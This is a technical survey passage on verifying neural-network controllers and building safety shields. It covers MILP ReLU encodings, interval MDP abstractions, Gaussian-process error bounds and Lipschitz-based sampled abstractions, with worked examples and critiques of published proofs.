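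A tighter bound would have needed fewer splits. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can describe a ReLU exactly. For a neuron with input t and output y, it uses a variable d that is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it is not:

y ≥ t, y ≥ 0, y ≤ t + M · d, y ≤ M · (1 − d)

Here M is a number larger than any value the neuron can take. With d = 0 the constraints force y = t, and with d = 1 they force y = 0. Maximising the score over [0.85, 0.9) under these constraints gives −0.03, which determines the action without another split. However, n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, and in the worst case the solver must check very many of them.

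If designers want probabilities, the third step must also account for the noise. *Beyond Interval MDPs* describes a method that divides the noise into parts and computes the set of states that the cell can reach under each part. The upper bound on the probability of moving to a target cell is the total probability of the parts whose set touches the target. The lower bound counts only the parts whose set lies entirely inside it. In the example, suppose the network goes forward from [0.8, 0.85) and the noise is divided into five equal parts. All five sets touch [0.9, 1.0) and two lie inside it, so the interval is [0.4, 1]. The true probability ranges from 0.5 to 1, depending on the starting state within the cell.

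### A robot that steers by laser scanner

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, apply these steps to a robot that has to avoid obstacles on a flat map. The robot carries a LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of its laser beams. A ReLU network turns the readings into a control input. Sun and colleagues assume that

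- the map is known and all obstacles have straight edges,
- the robot follows known linear equations, x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the control input,
- the scanner has no noise and always faces the same way.

They give the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that keeps a constant heading.

The scanner makes it harder to choose the cells because its readings can jump when a beam moves from one obstacle to another. Suppose a beam points east and hits a wall at x = 5 metres, so the reading is 5 − x, where x is the robot's position. If the robot moves north until the beam hits a box at x = 3 metres, the reading jumps to 3 − x. Sun and colleagues therefore cut the map so that, within each region, every beam always hits the same edge. They cut along lines drawn from every corner in the direction opposite to each beam. Inside a region, every reading is then a linear function of the position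 plus a constant, which a solver can handle. They divide the other state variables, such as speed, into equal boxes.

Their finite model has no probabilities. It starts with a transition between every pair of cells, and the solver removes each transition it proves impossible. A backward search then marks every cell from which the remaining transitions can lead to an obstacle. In a safety game, a cell is lost only if every action in it is dangerous. Here the network has already fixed the action, so one possible transition to a marked cell is enough to mark a cell. A robot that starts in an unmarked cell never collides, however long it runs. The method may also mark some safe cells.

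To remove a transition between two cells, the solver has to show that no point in the first cell makes the network steer the robot into the second. Sun and colleagues use a solver called SATEX, which combines two programs. One proposes which neurons are active, without using the weights. The other uses convex optimisation to test whether any point in the cell fits the proposal. If none does, the second program returns a small set of neuron states that cannot occur together, and the first program never proposes that combination again.

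These contradictions rule out almost all patterns of active and inactive neurons. A network with 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion such patterns, but only 11 were possible in the region that Sun and colleagues tested. They collect the contradictions once per region and reuse them for every transition that starts there. For a network with 32 neurons in three hidden layers, this cut the time for checking a transition from 389 seconds to 0.4 seconds. Without it, checking took longer than the one-hour limit for most of the networks they tried.

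Collecting the contradictions is slow, however, and the time depends more on the network's depth than on its size.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Time for one region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 43 s |
| 1 | 702 | 2 h 27 min |
| 2 | 102 | 4 min 53 s |
| 2 | 182 | 3 h 29 min |
| 3 | 62 | 3 h 30 min |

Dividing the map into regions took much less time. With 12 corners and 298 beams, the algorithm produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. But every region needs its own set of contradictions. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, collecting them took between 54 and 216 seconds in each of eight regions. At 100 seconds per region, 142,487 regions would take about 165 days on one computer, before the solver checks any transitions. Sun and colleagues time the steps separately and do not report a safe set for a complete system.

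### Failure bounds for reinforcement learning policies

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds the probability that a network fails within a fixed number of steps when its hardware is unreliable. In the experiments, the hardware carries out each action twice with probability 0.2. The environment is otherwise deterministic, and its equations are known.

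The MOSAIC algorithm creates boxes as it runs instead of using a fixed grid. It starts with boxes that cover the possible starting states, then computes a new box around all the states reachable from each one in a step. Before it can do this, it needs boxes in which the network always takes the same action. To find them, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks a given action. If the upper bound on this output over a box is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, the network picks it nowhere in the box. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and checks each half.

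Suppose the network pushes left in one part of a box and right in the other. In the finite model, an adversary chooses between the two parts. If it chooses the part where the network pushes left, the system moves to the box reached by one push with probability 0.8 and to the box reached by two pushes with probability 0.2. These probabilities are exact because each new box contains every possible successor, so an ordinary MDP is enough. The highest failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the failure probability from every starting point in the box.

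The tests used networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons to balance either a pendulum (two state variables) or a pole on a moving cart (four). MOSAIC looked seven steps ahead. Its models grew to about 225,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum, compared with about 75,000 states and 30 minutes for the cart. The output is a map of the starting states with a bound for each region. Parts of the pendulum's map had a bound of zero despite the faults, and splitting the riskier starting boxes revealed more such parts.

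*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to networks that assign each action a probability and then sample an action. These probabilities change gradually from point to point, so they still vary within each box however finely the state space is split. The finite model is therefore an interval MDP, which gives each action a probability interval. Because the environment is deterministic, the intervals describe how the network's action probabilities vary within a box.

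To get the intervals, Bacci and Parker solve two mixed-integer programs per action, one for the lowest score the action gets anywhere in the region and one for the highest. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

An action's probability is highest if its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. Suppose one action scores between 0.5 and 1 and the only other action between −0.5 and 0. The first action's probability is then at most e¹ / (e¹ + e^−0.5) = 0.82 and at least e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e⁰) = 0.62. (The formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the other action's lowest score instead of the lowest score. This must be a misprint, since it would give an upper bound of 0.38 here.)

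If an interval is wider than a chosen limit, the algorithm splits the region. It evaluates the network at 1,000 random points and chooses the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The regions can be boxes or shapes with diagonal sides, such as octagons. To save time, the algorithm can merge a new region into an older one that contains it.

Bacci and Parker trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons for three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, keeping a car from hitting the car in front, which drives at a constant speed, and keeping a pendulum close enough to upright to recover. The numbers of steps are roughly the most they could check in three hours.

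| Task | Steps | Regions | States in the model | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few starting states | 20 | boxes, merged | 411 | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | boxes, merged | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | boxes, not merged | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons, merged | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
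| Cruise control | 7 | boxes, merged | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, not merged | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes, merged | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 min |

The three rows for the ball with many starting states have bounds from 0.63 down to 0, although the true risk is 0 in all of them. So a high bound may only mean that the regions are too coarse. The cruise control network's true risk could be much lower than 0.031, but the method does not compute a lower bound that would show this.

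The short horizons are a more serious limitation. A bound for seven steps does not cover the eighth, and it can be applied again to the next seven only if the system is certain to be back among the starting states by then. To cover unlimited time, designers need a region that the system never leaves. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits a 2021 paper by Bacci and others with the first method for proving that a neural network policy keeps the system in such a region.

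### Verifying one network or shielding any network

A network can pass verification even if a shield would keep interrupting it. With a risk limit of 0.2, the shield on the cell [0.8, 0.9) would stop the tiny network every time it went forward between 0.8 and 0.82, although going forward there is harmless. Smaller cells would fix this, but not Heck and colleagues' example with the states L and R, where every safe shield interrupts some controller that a verifier could approve.

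A verifier can also ignore states that the system never reaches under the network's control. For the bouncing ball with few starting states, 411 abstract states were enough, whereas Brorholt and colleagues' shield for a similar ball needed hundreds of thousands of cells on an ordinary grid. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their ball loses a random amount of speed at each bounce and their shield has no time limit.

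Designers have to repeat the check whenever they retrain the network. In Bacci and Parker's 2022 experiments, a check took between one minute and almost three hours. Repeating it after each of the thousands of updates in a training run is impractical, so verification does not make training safe. A shield stays valid when the network changes, and the time needed to compute it doesn't depend on the network's size. But with the verifiers described here, adding a few dozen neurons can increase the time for a check from minutes to hours.

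If verification fails, designers often do not know whether the network is dangerous or the cells are too large. They can search for a failure in simulation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification and describes it as effective for finding bugs, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that the network is safe. A shield would at least correct the network's dangerous actions.

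### When the equations are unknown

If nobody knows the system's equations, the third step fails. Designers can still divide the state space and bound the network's output, which requires only the network's weights, but they cannot compute the set of states the system can reach from each cell. *Beyond Interval MDPs* assumes that the user can compute these sets or slightly larger ones. Recorded transitions alone cannot replace the sets, because the recordings cover only some of the points in a cell.

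It is often better to learn only the system's response to each action, and keep the second step as it is, than to treat the network and the system as a single unknown system and sample its transitions. Sampling the combined system avoids analysing the network, but any bound on how fast the combined system can change must then include the network. Suppose the next state changes by at most 1 unit per unit of change in the current state and by at most 0.1 per unit of change in the control input. If the network's output can change by 50 units per unit of change in the state, the Lipschitz constant of the combined system can be as high as 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6. If the network switches between separate actions, such as *hold* and *forward*, the combined system has no finite constant, because the next state jumps where the action changes. Samples of the combined system also can't be reused for the next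 version of the network.

Specialised software exists for the second step, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one such tool in control problems. For the third step, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys ways of building finite abstractions from data. Indirect methods first learn a model of the dynamics, for example by Gaussian process regression, and then build the abstraction from that model. Direct methods skip the learned model, and some give guarantees for the entire state space at a stated confidence level. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a second neural network as a safety certificate, without using cells.

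Systems with many state variables remain a problem for all methods that use cells. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) addresses this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a state into a few numbers, and builds the finite model by dividing up the compressed space. Several real states can have the same compressed state but different next states, so a compressed state can have a set of successors even without noise. Existing abstraction methods assume a well-defined next state, so the paper develops a framework that allows for such sets and still gives formal guarantees for the original system.

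## A shield from Gaussian process regression

Reed and Lahijanian build a shield for a continuous system from recorded transitions. They learn a function that predicts how the system responds to each action, use these functions to build an interval MDP over a grid of cells, and remove actions until the most dangerous remaining policy is safe enough. The guarantee depends on how well they bound the error of the learned functions, including at points where they have no data.

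### What the method assumes

The system has the form

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + vₖ

where the state x has n components, u comes from a finite list of actions, f is an unknown function and v is random noise. An action can be a whole control law, such as "point at the sun", that runs for one time step. Each component of the noise stays between −σᵥ and σᵥ. For every action, the designers have samples that pair a state with the state observed one step later.

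Only f is unknown. The designers must know the noise distribution, because the interval formulas use the probability that the noise falls into a given range. Badings and colleagues' tool does not require this.

The noise has to be bounded because Reed and Lahijanian want guarantees for unlimited time. Gaussian noise can produce arbitrarily large disturbances, which is a problem if the system must stay in a bounded region. Suppose the controller could return the system to the centre of the region at every step, and both edges were five standard deviations away. The noise would still push the system out with a probability of about 6 in 10 million per step, or more than 99% over ten million steps. No controller can prevent this, because the chance of being pushed out is at least some fixed amount from every position in the region. Bounded noise removes this obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee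 that a safe controller exists.

The designers also need a limit on how f behaves between samples. Reed and Lahijanian express it with a kernel, a function κ(x, x′) that measures how similar two states are. The squared exponential kernel is a common choice:

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

The kernel κ equals 1 for identical states and approaches 0 when the distance between states is much larger than the length scale l. Weighted sums of copies of κ centred on different points, together with the limits of such sums, form a class of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function in this class has a kernel norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The assumption is that every component of f, under every action, belongs to the class and has a kernel norm of at most B.

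For example, a function that rises from −1 to 1 between two points with kernel value κ has a norm of at least √(2 / (1 − κ)). With l = 1, this minimum is 2 if the points are 1.18 apart and 10 if they are 0.2 apart. Setting B to 5 therefore rules out such a rise over a distance of 0.2.

### Predicting the next state

Gaussian process regression predicts each component of f with a weighted sum of observed values:

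μ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the value observed in sample i. Samples from states similar to x usually get the most weight. The weights are

w(x) = (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the sampled states, K contains the kernel values between the sampled states themselves, and s is a smoothing parameter that the designers choose. The method also computes a number σ(x), with σ(x)² = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀw(x), which is small near the samples and large far from them.

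In the textbook version, f is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution over functions, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction error. Here f is fixed and the noise isn't Gaussian, so σ(x) doesn't have that meaning. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, prove a bound for this case. At any point x, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the samples,

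|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x) · √(B² − c) + σᵥ · ‖w(x)‖ · √(2 ln(2/δ))

The first term bounds the error that would remain if the samples had no noise. The number c measures how much of B² the function needs to fit the samples. Optimising over all possible noise values gives a safe lower estimate of c. The second term bounds the effect of the noise. It uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires noise with zero mean, although the designers can treat a constant offset as part of f.

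Averaging makes the second term small. If 100 samples each have a weight of 0.01, then ‖w(x)‖ is 0.1. With σᵥ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the noise term is about 0.0033, a third of the largest possible disturbance. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian also prove a deterministic bound for the worst possible noise in every sample. It replaces the second term with σᵥ · Σ |wᵢ(x)|, which is 0.01 in the example. This bound is wider but holds with certainty at every point simultaneously.

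### Deep kernels

Reed and Lahijanian use deep kernel learning, in which a neural network ψ first transforms the states:

κ_deep(x, x′) = κ(ψ(x), ψ(x′))

They train the network to predict the next state. Two states that are far apart but respond alike to an action can then count as similar, so a sample from one helps predict the other's next state. The following table shows how much this improved the bounds in tests by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian. Each entry is an average over 10,000 test points, with the errors of all state variables added together and δ = 0.05.

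| System | Kernel | Actual error | Probabilistic bound | Deterministic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 2 variables | ordinary | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Nonlinear, 2 variables | deep | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Car, 3 variables | ordinary | 0.12 | 1.06 | 2.13 |
| Car, 3 variables | deep | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Car, 5 variables | ordinary | 0.68 | 6.16 | 13.0 |
| Car, 5 variables | deep | 0.06 | 0.40 | 1.43 |

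An older bound, which covers a wider class of noise, gave 13.67 for the three-variable car with the ordinary kernel.

Deep kernels also save time by allowing fewer samples in the weighted sum. To build the intervals, a program has to bound the prediction over every cell, and the work per cell grows with the square of the number of samples in that sum. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, needed 91 hours to verify a two-variable system with 2,000 samples and 16,384 cells. Reed and Lahijanian, in their two-variable tests, train the network on all 1,000 samples for each action but use only 100 in the weighted sum.

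This reuse of data creates a gap in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality applies to weights that don't depend on the noise, but here the weights depend on the network, which was trained on the same 100 samples and so depends on their noise. Keeping those samples out of the training set would close the gap. The deterministic bound isn't affected, because it allows for any noise.

The norm assumption is also harder to justify for a deep kernel. Every function in the new class depends on x only through ψ(x). If the network gives two states the same features but f takes different values at those states, f lies outside the class, so no value of B is large enough.

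Even for an ordinary kernel, the designers need to get B from somewhere. Jackson and colleagues propose the formula

‖f‖ ≤ (largest |f(x)| in the region) / √(smallest kernel value in the region)

and Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian recommend it. They also infer from it that a deep kernel can use the same B as the ordinary kernel. But the formula is wrong. Take a function that rises steadily from −1 to 1 over an interval of length 0.2, with l = 1. Its norm is at least 10, as calculated above. Its largest absolute value is 1 and the smallest kernel value on the interval is 0.98, so the formula gives 1.01. The mistake is in the proof, which compares two matrices entry by entry, although it needs their difference to be positive semidefinite. The error bounds themselves are unaffected because they take B as given, but designers need another way to find it.

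### From predictions to intervals

For each cell and action, the program computes the set of predicted next states. It divides the possible noise into parts and handles each part separately, as in the method for known equations described earlier. It then allows for the learning error ε, the largest value of the error bound in the cell. It shrinks the target cell by ε on every side to find the lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and expands the target cell by ε on every side to find the upper bound.

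The formulas also contain the probability that the error bound holds. For a state with n components, let g = (1 − δ)ⁿ. Then

- the lower bound is g times the total probability of the noise parts whose predicted set lies inside the shrunken target, and
- the upper bound adds the full probability of each noise part whose predicted set touches the expanded target, and 1 − g times the probability of every other part.

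In the earlier example of a system on a line, positions from 1.0 on are unsafe, and *forward* adds 0.1 plus noise between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose the designers have learned this function to within 0.005, with δ = 0.01, and divide the noise into five equal parts. From the cell [0.8, 0.85), the predictions for the two highest parts run from 0.91 to 0.98 and from 0.93 to 1.0. Only the first fits inside the shrunken target [0.905, 0.995], so the lower bound on the probability of moving to [0.9, 1.0) is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, compared with 0.4 when the equations were known.

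The unsafe region, expanded by 0.005, starts at 0.995. Only the highest part of the noise reaches it, so the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. The true probability is zero. Dividing the noise into 20 parts lowers the bound to about 0.06. No division of the noise can lower the bound below 0.01, because of the factor g.

### Removing actions and starting again

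The program combines the interval MDP with the violation automaton and computes the shield as follows:

1. Allow every action in every product state. Set V to 1 in the bad states and 0 elsewhere.
2. Compute the worst-case risk of each allowed action from the current values of V. Remove every action whose risk is at least p. If no action would remain in some state, keep the least risky one.
3. If step 2 removed anything, reset V to its starting values and return to step 2.
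4. Otherwise, set V in each state to the highest risk among its allowed actions and return to step 2. Stop when no value changes by more than a small tolerance.

V is calculated for the most dangerous behaviour that the shield still permits, whereas many of the shields described earlier assume that the controller behaves as carefully as possible after the current step. If V is below p in the starting state, the limit therefore applies to the whole run. The reset is necessary because the old values of V include risks from actions that the program has just removed.

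As with any value iteration that stops early, the final V can be slightly too low, which interval iteration would fix.

When the shield is computed, every reset follows the removal of at least one action from one state, so the number of resets is at most the number of states times the number of actions. This suggests a much smaller worst case than the one Reed and Lahijanian give. They state that the running time can grow with the factorial of the number of actions, which is about 10⁴⁰ for 35 actions. In the experiments, computing the shield took far less time than building the interval MDP.

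### Tests with two variables

Reed and Lahijanian first tested the method on a nonlinear system with two variables, each between −2 and 2, and noise between −0.01 and 0.01. They collected 1,000 samples per action and set p to 0.05. The system had to stay inside the square in two tests, one without obstacles and one with them.

A third test used a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier, a longer version of the rule about the wet robot and the charger. The agent earned rewards inside a wet area and had to avoid obstacles and return to a charging station. After getting wet, it had to visit a drying area or wait three steps before charging.

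Building the interval MDP took about 16 minutes in each test, and computing the shield took less than a second. Simulations of 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting points per test produced no violations. At 99% confidence, the average risk for such starting points is therefore below about five in a million, far below the permitted 5%. The shielded agent in the third test could still alternate between the rewards and the charger indefinitely.

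### The spacecraft

The larger test used a satellite similar to the one for which Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian had counted transitions. Its 35 actions are pointing at the sun, sending data to Earth, slowing the reaction wheels and imaging each of 32 targets. The model's six variables are the satellite's battery charge, its normalised wheel speed, three rotation rates and the angle between its orientation and the sun. A small random torque disturbs the satellite. It is unsafe if its charge falls below 20% or its normalised wheel speed exceeds 1.2.

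Reed and Lahijanian generated 125,000 samples per action in the Basilisk simulator, about 4.4 million in total, with one-minute time steps. They divided the state space into 51,450 cells. Building the interval MDP took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes.

The cells amount to an average of only about six divisions per variable. Halving their width in every dimension would produce 64 times as many, and if the time grew in proportion, the 17 hours would become about 45 days.

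The rule required the satellite to stay safe for the next two steps. (The printed formula refers to the next step twice, which must be a misprint.) The shield guaranteed this for 59.6% of the cells, and for another 20.4%, no action could guarantee it. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, the program couldn't certify a single action.

The satellite may still have a safe controller despite that result. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* explains that a conservative abstraction can fail to yield a controller even when one exists. Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the variables used caused the failure. For example, the normalised wheel speed doesn't give the direction of the wheels' momentum.

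The choice of variables also affects the two-step guarantee. The method assumes that the six variables and the action determine the next state, apart from bounded random noise. But how much the battery charges also depends on whether the satellite is in Earth's shadow, which is not among the six variables. To treat such effects as noise, the designers have to bound them and know their distribution, and the effects must be independent from one step to the next. The shadow's effect is not independent, because the shadow lasts for many minutes. The guarantee therefore depends on the satellite fitting the model, which the experiment doesn't establish.

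In a separate test, Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 satellites for ten orbits each. All stayed safe with the shield, but without it all failed well before the end, usually because they ran out of power. Ten low orbits take about 15 hours, or roughly 900 decisions. Over that time, a guarantee of 95% for every two steps ensures a survival probability of only about one in ten billion, even if the satellite is always in a certified cell. The shield performed much better than this in the simulations, which imply a risk per flight below about 0.5% at 99% confidence.

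However, a random policy, not a trained network, controlled the satellites. A policy that chooses evenly among the 35 actions points a satellite at the sun about one minute in 35, so its failure without a shield is unsurprising. As with Brorholt and colleagues' random agent, the test doesn't rule out that a trained network would find a gap in the shield. Reed and Lahijanian acknowledge that more evidence is needed on how their shields interact with deep reinforcement learning.

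### A network that changes its action within a cell

The theorem that transfers the guarantee to the real system applies only to policies that take the same action everywhere in a cell. A neural network can choose different actions within a cell, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the controllers Reed and Lahijanian designed the shield for. But the restriction is unnecessary, as the following proof by induction shows.

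Let Wₖ(x, z) be the highest probability of breaking the rule within k steps, starting from the exact state x with the automaton in state z. The maximum is over all controllers that take only permitted actions, including those that use the exact state, the history or random choices. Let Vₖ(q, z) be the value for cell q and automaton state z after k rounds of value iteration with the finished shield. The claim is that Wₖ(x, z) ≤ Vₖ(q, z) for every point x in q.

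For k = 0, both numbers are 1 if the automaton has already reached a final state and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the claim holds for k, and let the controller take a permitted action a at x. The system moves to each cell q′ with some probability T(x, a, q′), and the automaton moves to a state z′. By assumption, the remaining risk is at most Vₖ(q′, z′) wherever in q′ the system lands. The risk over k + 1 steps is therefore at most

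Σ T(x, a, q′) · Vₖ(q′, z′)

If the intervals are valid, the adversary could have chosen these probabilities, so the sum is at most the worst-case risk of a. This risk is at most Vₖ₊₁(q, z), the maximum of the worst-case risk over all permitted actions. If the controller chooses at random, its risk is an average of such sums, so the same bound applies. The claim therefore holds for every k. It also holds for unlimited time, because every violation happens after finitely many steps.

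A network can choose a different permitted action at every point of a cell because V is already calculated for the most dangerous one. Jackson and colleagues prove a theorem for every strategy by a similar induction, and Reed and Lahijanian cite it in their proof. Reed and Lahijanian therefore already had the result they needed without the restriction.

### Whether the shield is maximal

Reed and Lahijanian also claim that their algorithm keeps the largest possible set of safe policies. Heck and colleagues' general impossibility result implies that it cannot keep every safe policy. Reed and Lahijanian's proof suggests a weaker claim, that the algorithm never removes an action it could safely have kept, but a small example shows that this is also false.

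A system has two ordinary states, A and B. In each, the controller can take a completely safe exit or a risky action that leads to failure with probability 0.03 and to the other state with probability 0.97. The violation threshold is 0.05, and all probabilities are exact.

In the first round, the risky action has a risk of 0.03 in both states, so the algorithm keeps it and sets V to 0.03 in both. In the next round, its risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.059, which exceeds the threshold. The algorithm removes the risky action from both states at once and starts again. Only the exits remain, and the final risk is zero, but a shield could have kept the risky action in one of the two states.

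| Where the shield allows the risky action | Worst risk from A | Worst risk from B |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (the algorithm's result) | 0 | 0 |
| only in A | 0.03 | 0 |
| only in B | 0 | 0.03 |
| in both | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm can remove an action that could be safe. It removes the risky action in A because the action's value, 0.059, reaches the threshold, but that value applies only if the controller may also take the risky action in B. Once the action in B is forbidden, the action in A has a risk of only 0.03, yet the algorithm never restores it. The proof wrongly assumes that an action can't be safe if its value reaches the threshold.

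The safety guarantee still holds, since removing too many actions doesn't make a shield unsafe. A simple repair would be to try restoring the removed actions one at a time and keep each one that leaves every certified state below the threshold. In the example, this would restore the action in whichever state the program tried first. The agent's success in the task with the charger shows that the shield left enough freedom for that task. It doesn't establish that the shield is maximal, though Reed and Lahijanian take it as evidence of that.

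Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budget shield handles the example better because it lets the controller use almost all the permitted risk, while Reed and Lahijanian's shield lets it use none. A controller that starts in A with a budget of 0.05 can take the risky action, which carries a risk of 0.03, and declare a budget of up to 0.02 / 0.97 ≈ 0.0206 for B. If it reaches B, it can take the risky action again with a probability of about 0.69, since 0.69 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0206.

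### A learning error is not redrawn at every step

The interval formulas multiply the chance of a learning error into every transition, as if the error were redrawn at each step. But f is fixed and the designers draw the dataset only once, so if the learned model is wrong about a cell, it is equally wrong at every visit.

The formulas come from Jackson and colleagues, whose system has noisy measurements but no random disturbances, so from any exact state, a given action leads to a given cell with probability 0 or 1. But their formula can give an interval such as [0.95, 1]. The 0.95 is the designers' confidence about f, but the model checker uses it as the probability that the system moves to that cell.

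This makes the shield too pessimistic when the learned model is correct. At every step, the adversary can send the system to an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, whatever the controller does. For two variables and δ = 0.01, this probability is about 0.02 per step and 0.059 over three steps, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05. Over unlimited time, the worst-case risk is 1 for any positive δ.

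Reed and Lahijanian don't report the δ they used. Their program certified safety for all time in the two-variable tests. Under these formulas, this is possible only if δ was zero or so small that value iteration stopped before the risk could build up. For the spacecraft, a positive δ would have prevented certification for all time, even with better variables.

The formulas can also be too optimistic. Suppose a shield covers 10,000 pairs of cells and actions, and the error bound for each pair fails independently with probability 0.001. About ten bounds will then be wrong, and the chance that all are correct is less than one in ten thousand. In the worst case, each wrong bound permits an action that leads straight to failure. The formulas give this a risk of about 0.001 per step. But a network trained on the real system might learn to take one of these actions in every run because it earns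 a high reward, and the system would then fail every time.

A valid guarantee states the violation threshold separately from the confidence level, which applies to the learned model. For example, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian's paper on error bounds reports that a pendulum stays safe for ten steps with 99.9% probability, at 95% confidence.

This kind of guarantee requires all the bounds to hold at once. The spacecraft model has 51,450 × 35 × 6, or about 10.8 million, combinations of cell, action and variable. For an overall confidence of 99%, each bound may fail with a probability of about one in a billion. The noise term is then only about 2.4 times as wide as it is at δ = 0.05, and the other term doesn't change.

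The shield uses the worst error in each cell, so even within a single cell the bound must hold at every point simultaneously. The proof has another gap here. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian prove their bound for one point at a time, then take its largest value in a region and conclude that it holds throughout the region with the same probability. This doesn't follow, because the samples are weighted differently at each point, so with the same dataset the bound can hold at one point and fail at another. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, point out that the bound doesn't hold uniformly over the input domain.

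Teutsch and colleagues also provide a replacement bound. They cover the state space with an imaginary grid of Z points, make the bound hold at all of them simultaneously, and add a term for the distance to the nearest grid point. This requires a kernel that doesn't change too sharply. The factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) in the noise term becomes √(2 ln(4Z/δ)). Only the number of grid points enters the formula, so there is no need to compute anything at them.

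For the spacecraft, the designers would need one such bound for each combination of action and variable, 210 in total. With 1,000 grid points along each of the six dimensions, Z is 10¹⁸. At an overall confidence of 99%, the factor is about 10.3, compared with 2.7 for a single point at δ = 0.05. When all the bounds hold simultaneously, the designers can set g to 1 in the interval formulas. The intervals then contain the true probabilities at every step, so the risk from learning error doesn't grow over time.

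An alternative is the deterministic bound, which covers every point and needs no confidence level but still depends on B. In the tests with deep kernels, it was two to four times as wide as the probabilistic bound for a single point.

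## Abstractions from sampled transitions and a Lipschitz bound

The Gaussian process method needs the distribution of the noise and a bound on a kernel norm that few engineers would know how to supply. Another line of work learns no function at all and simply counts where sampled transitions end. Instead of those two assumptions, it needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number for which

|f(x₁, u, η) − f(x₂, u, η)| ≤ L · |x₁ − x₂|

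for all states x₁ and x₂, every input u and every noise value η. If L is 2, two starting points 1 cm apart lead to next states at most 2 cm apart, as long as the input and the noise are the same.

### How the required knowledge shrank

Early data-driven abstractions assumed known dynamics and used data only for the noise. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo et al., 2024) builds on a method of this kind. It assumes that f is known in x′ = f(x, u) + w and that samples of the noise w are available. Each action in the finite model corresponds to the centre of a target cell. From any point in the current cell, the controller applies the input that would take the system exactly to that centre if there were no noise. Where the system lands then depends only on the noise, so every point in the cell has the same transition probabilities, which can be estimated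 from the noise samples.

This fails if no single destination can be reached from every point in the cell. In one of Coppola and colleagues' examples, no cell has such a destination, so the model has no actions. They therefore let an action aim for any of several neighbouring centres. The transition probabilities then depend on the starting point again, so each action needs a set of distributions.

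Later methods did not need f, but according to *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025), they still needed separate samples of the noise-free motion and of the noise. These can't be collected for a drone flying outdoors, for example, because nobody can switch off the wind. The paper's method needs only an upper bound on L and recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. The noise can enter the dynamics in any way, and its distribution can be unknown.

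### From one sample to a whole cell

Suppose a sample started at xᵢ and ended at xᵢ⁺. If the system had started from any other point x in the same cell and met the same noise, it would have ended within L · |x − xᵢ| of xᵢ⁺. This is true whatever the noise was, so the designers don't need to know its value.

DARSY, the tool by Badings and colleagues, uses this fact to build an interval MDP. For each cell and input, it takes M samples and proceeds as follows:

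1. Around each observed successor xᵢ⁺, it draws a box whose radius is L times the distance from xᵢ to the farthest point of the starting cell.
2. For each target cell, it counts the boxes that lie entirely inside the cell and the boxes that at least touch it.
3. It computes the lower end of the probability interval from the first count and the upper end from the second, using the Clopper-Pearson formula.

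If the designers knew exactly which states the cell could lead to under each noise value, both counts would follow binomial distributions, and Clopper-Pearson would apply directly. The boxes contain these sets of states, so the first count can only be too low and the second only too high, and both errors widen the interval. The interval covers the transition probability from every point in the cell, including unsampled points.

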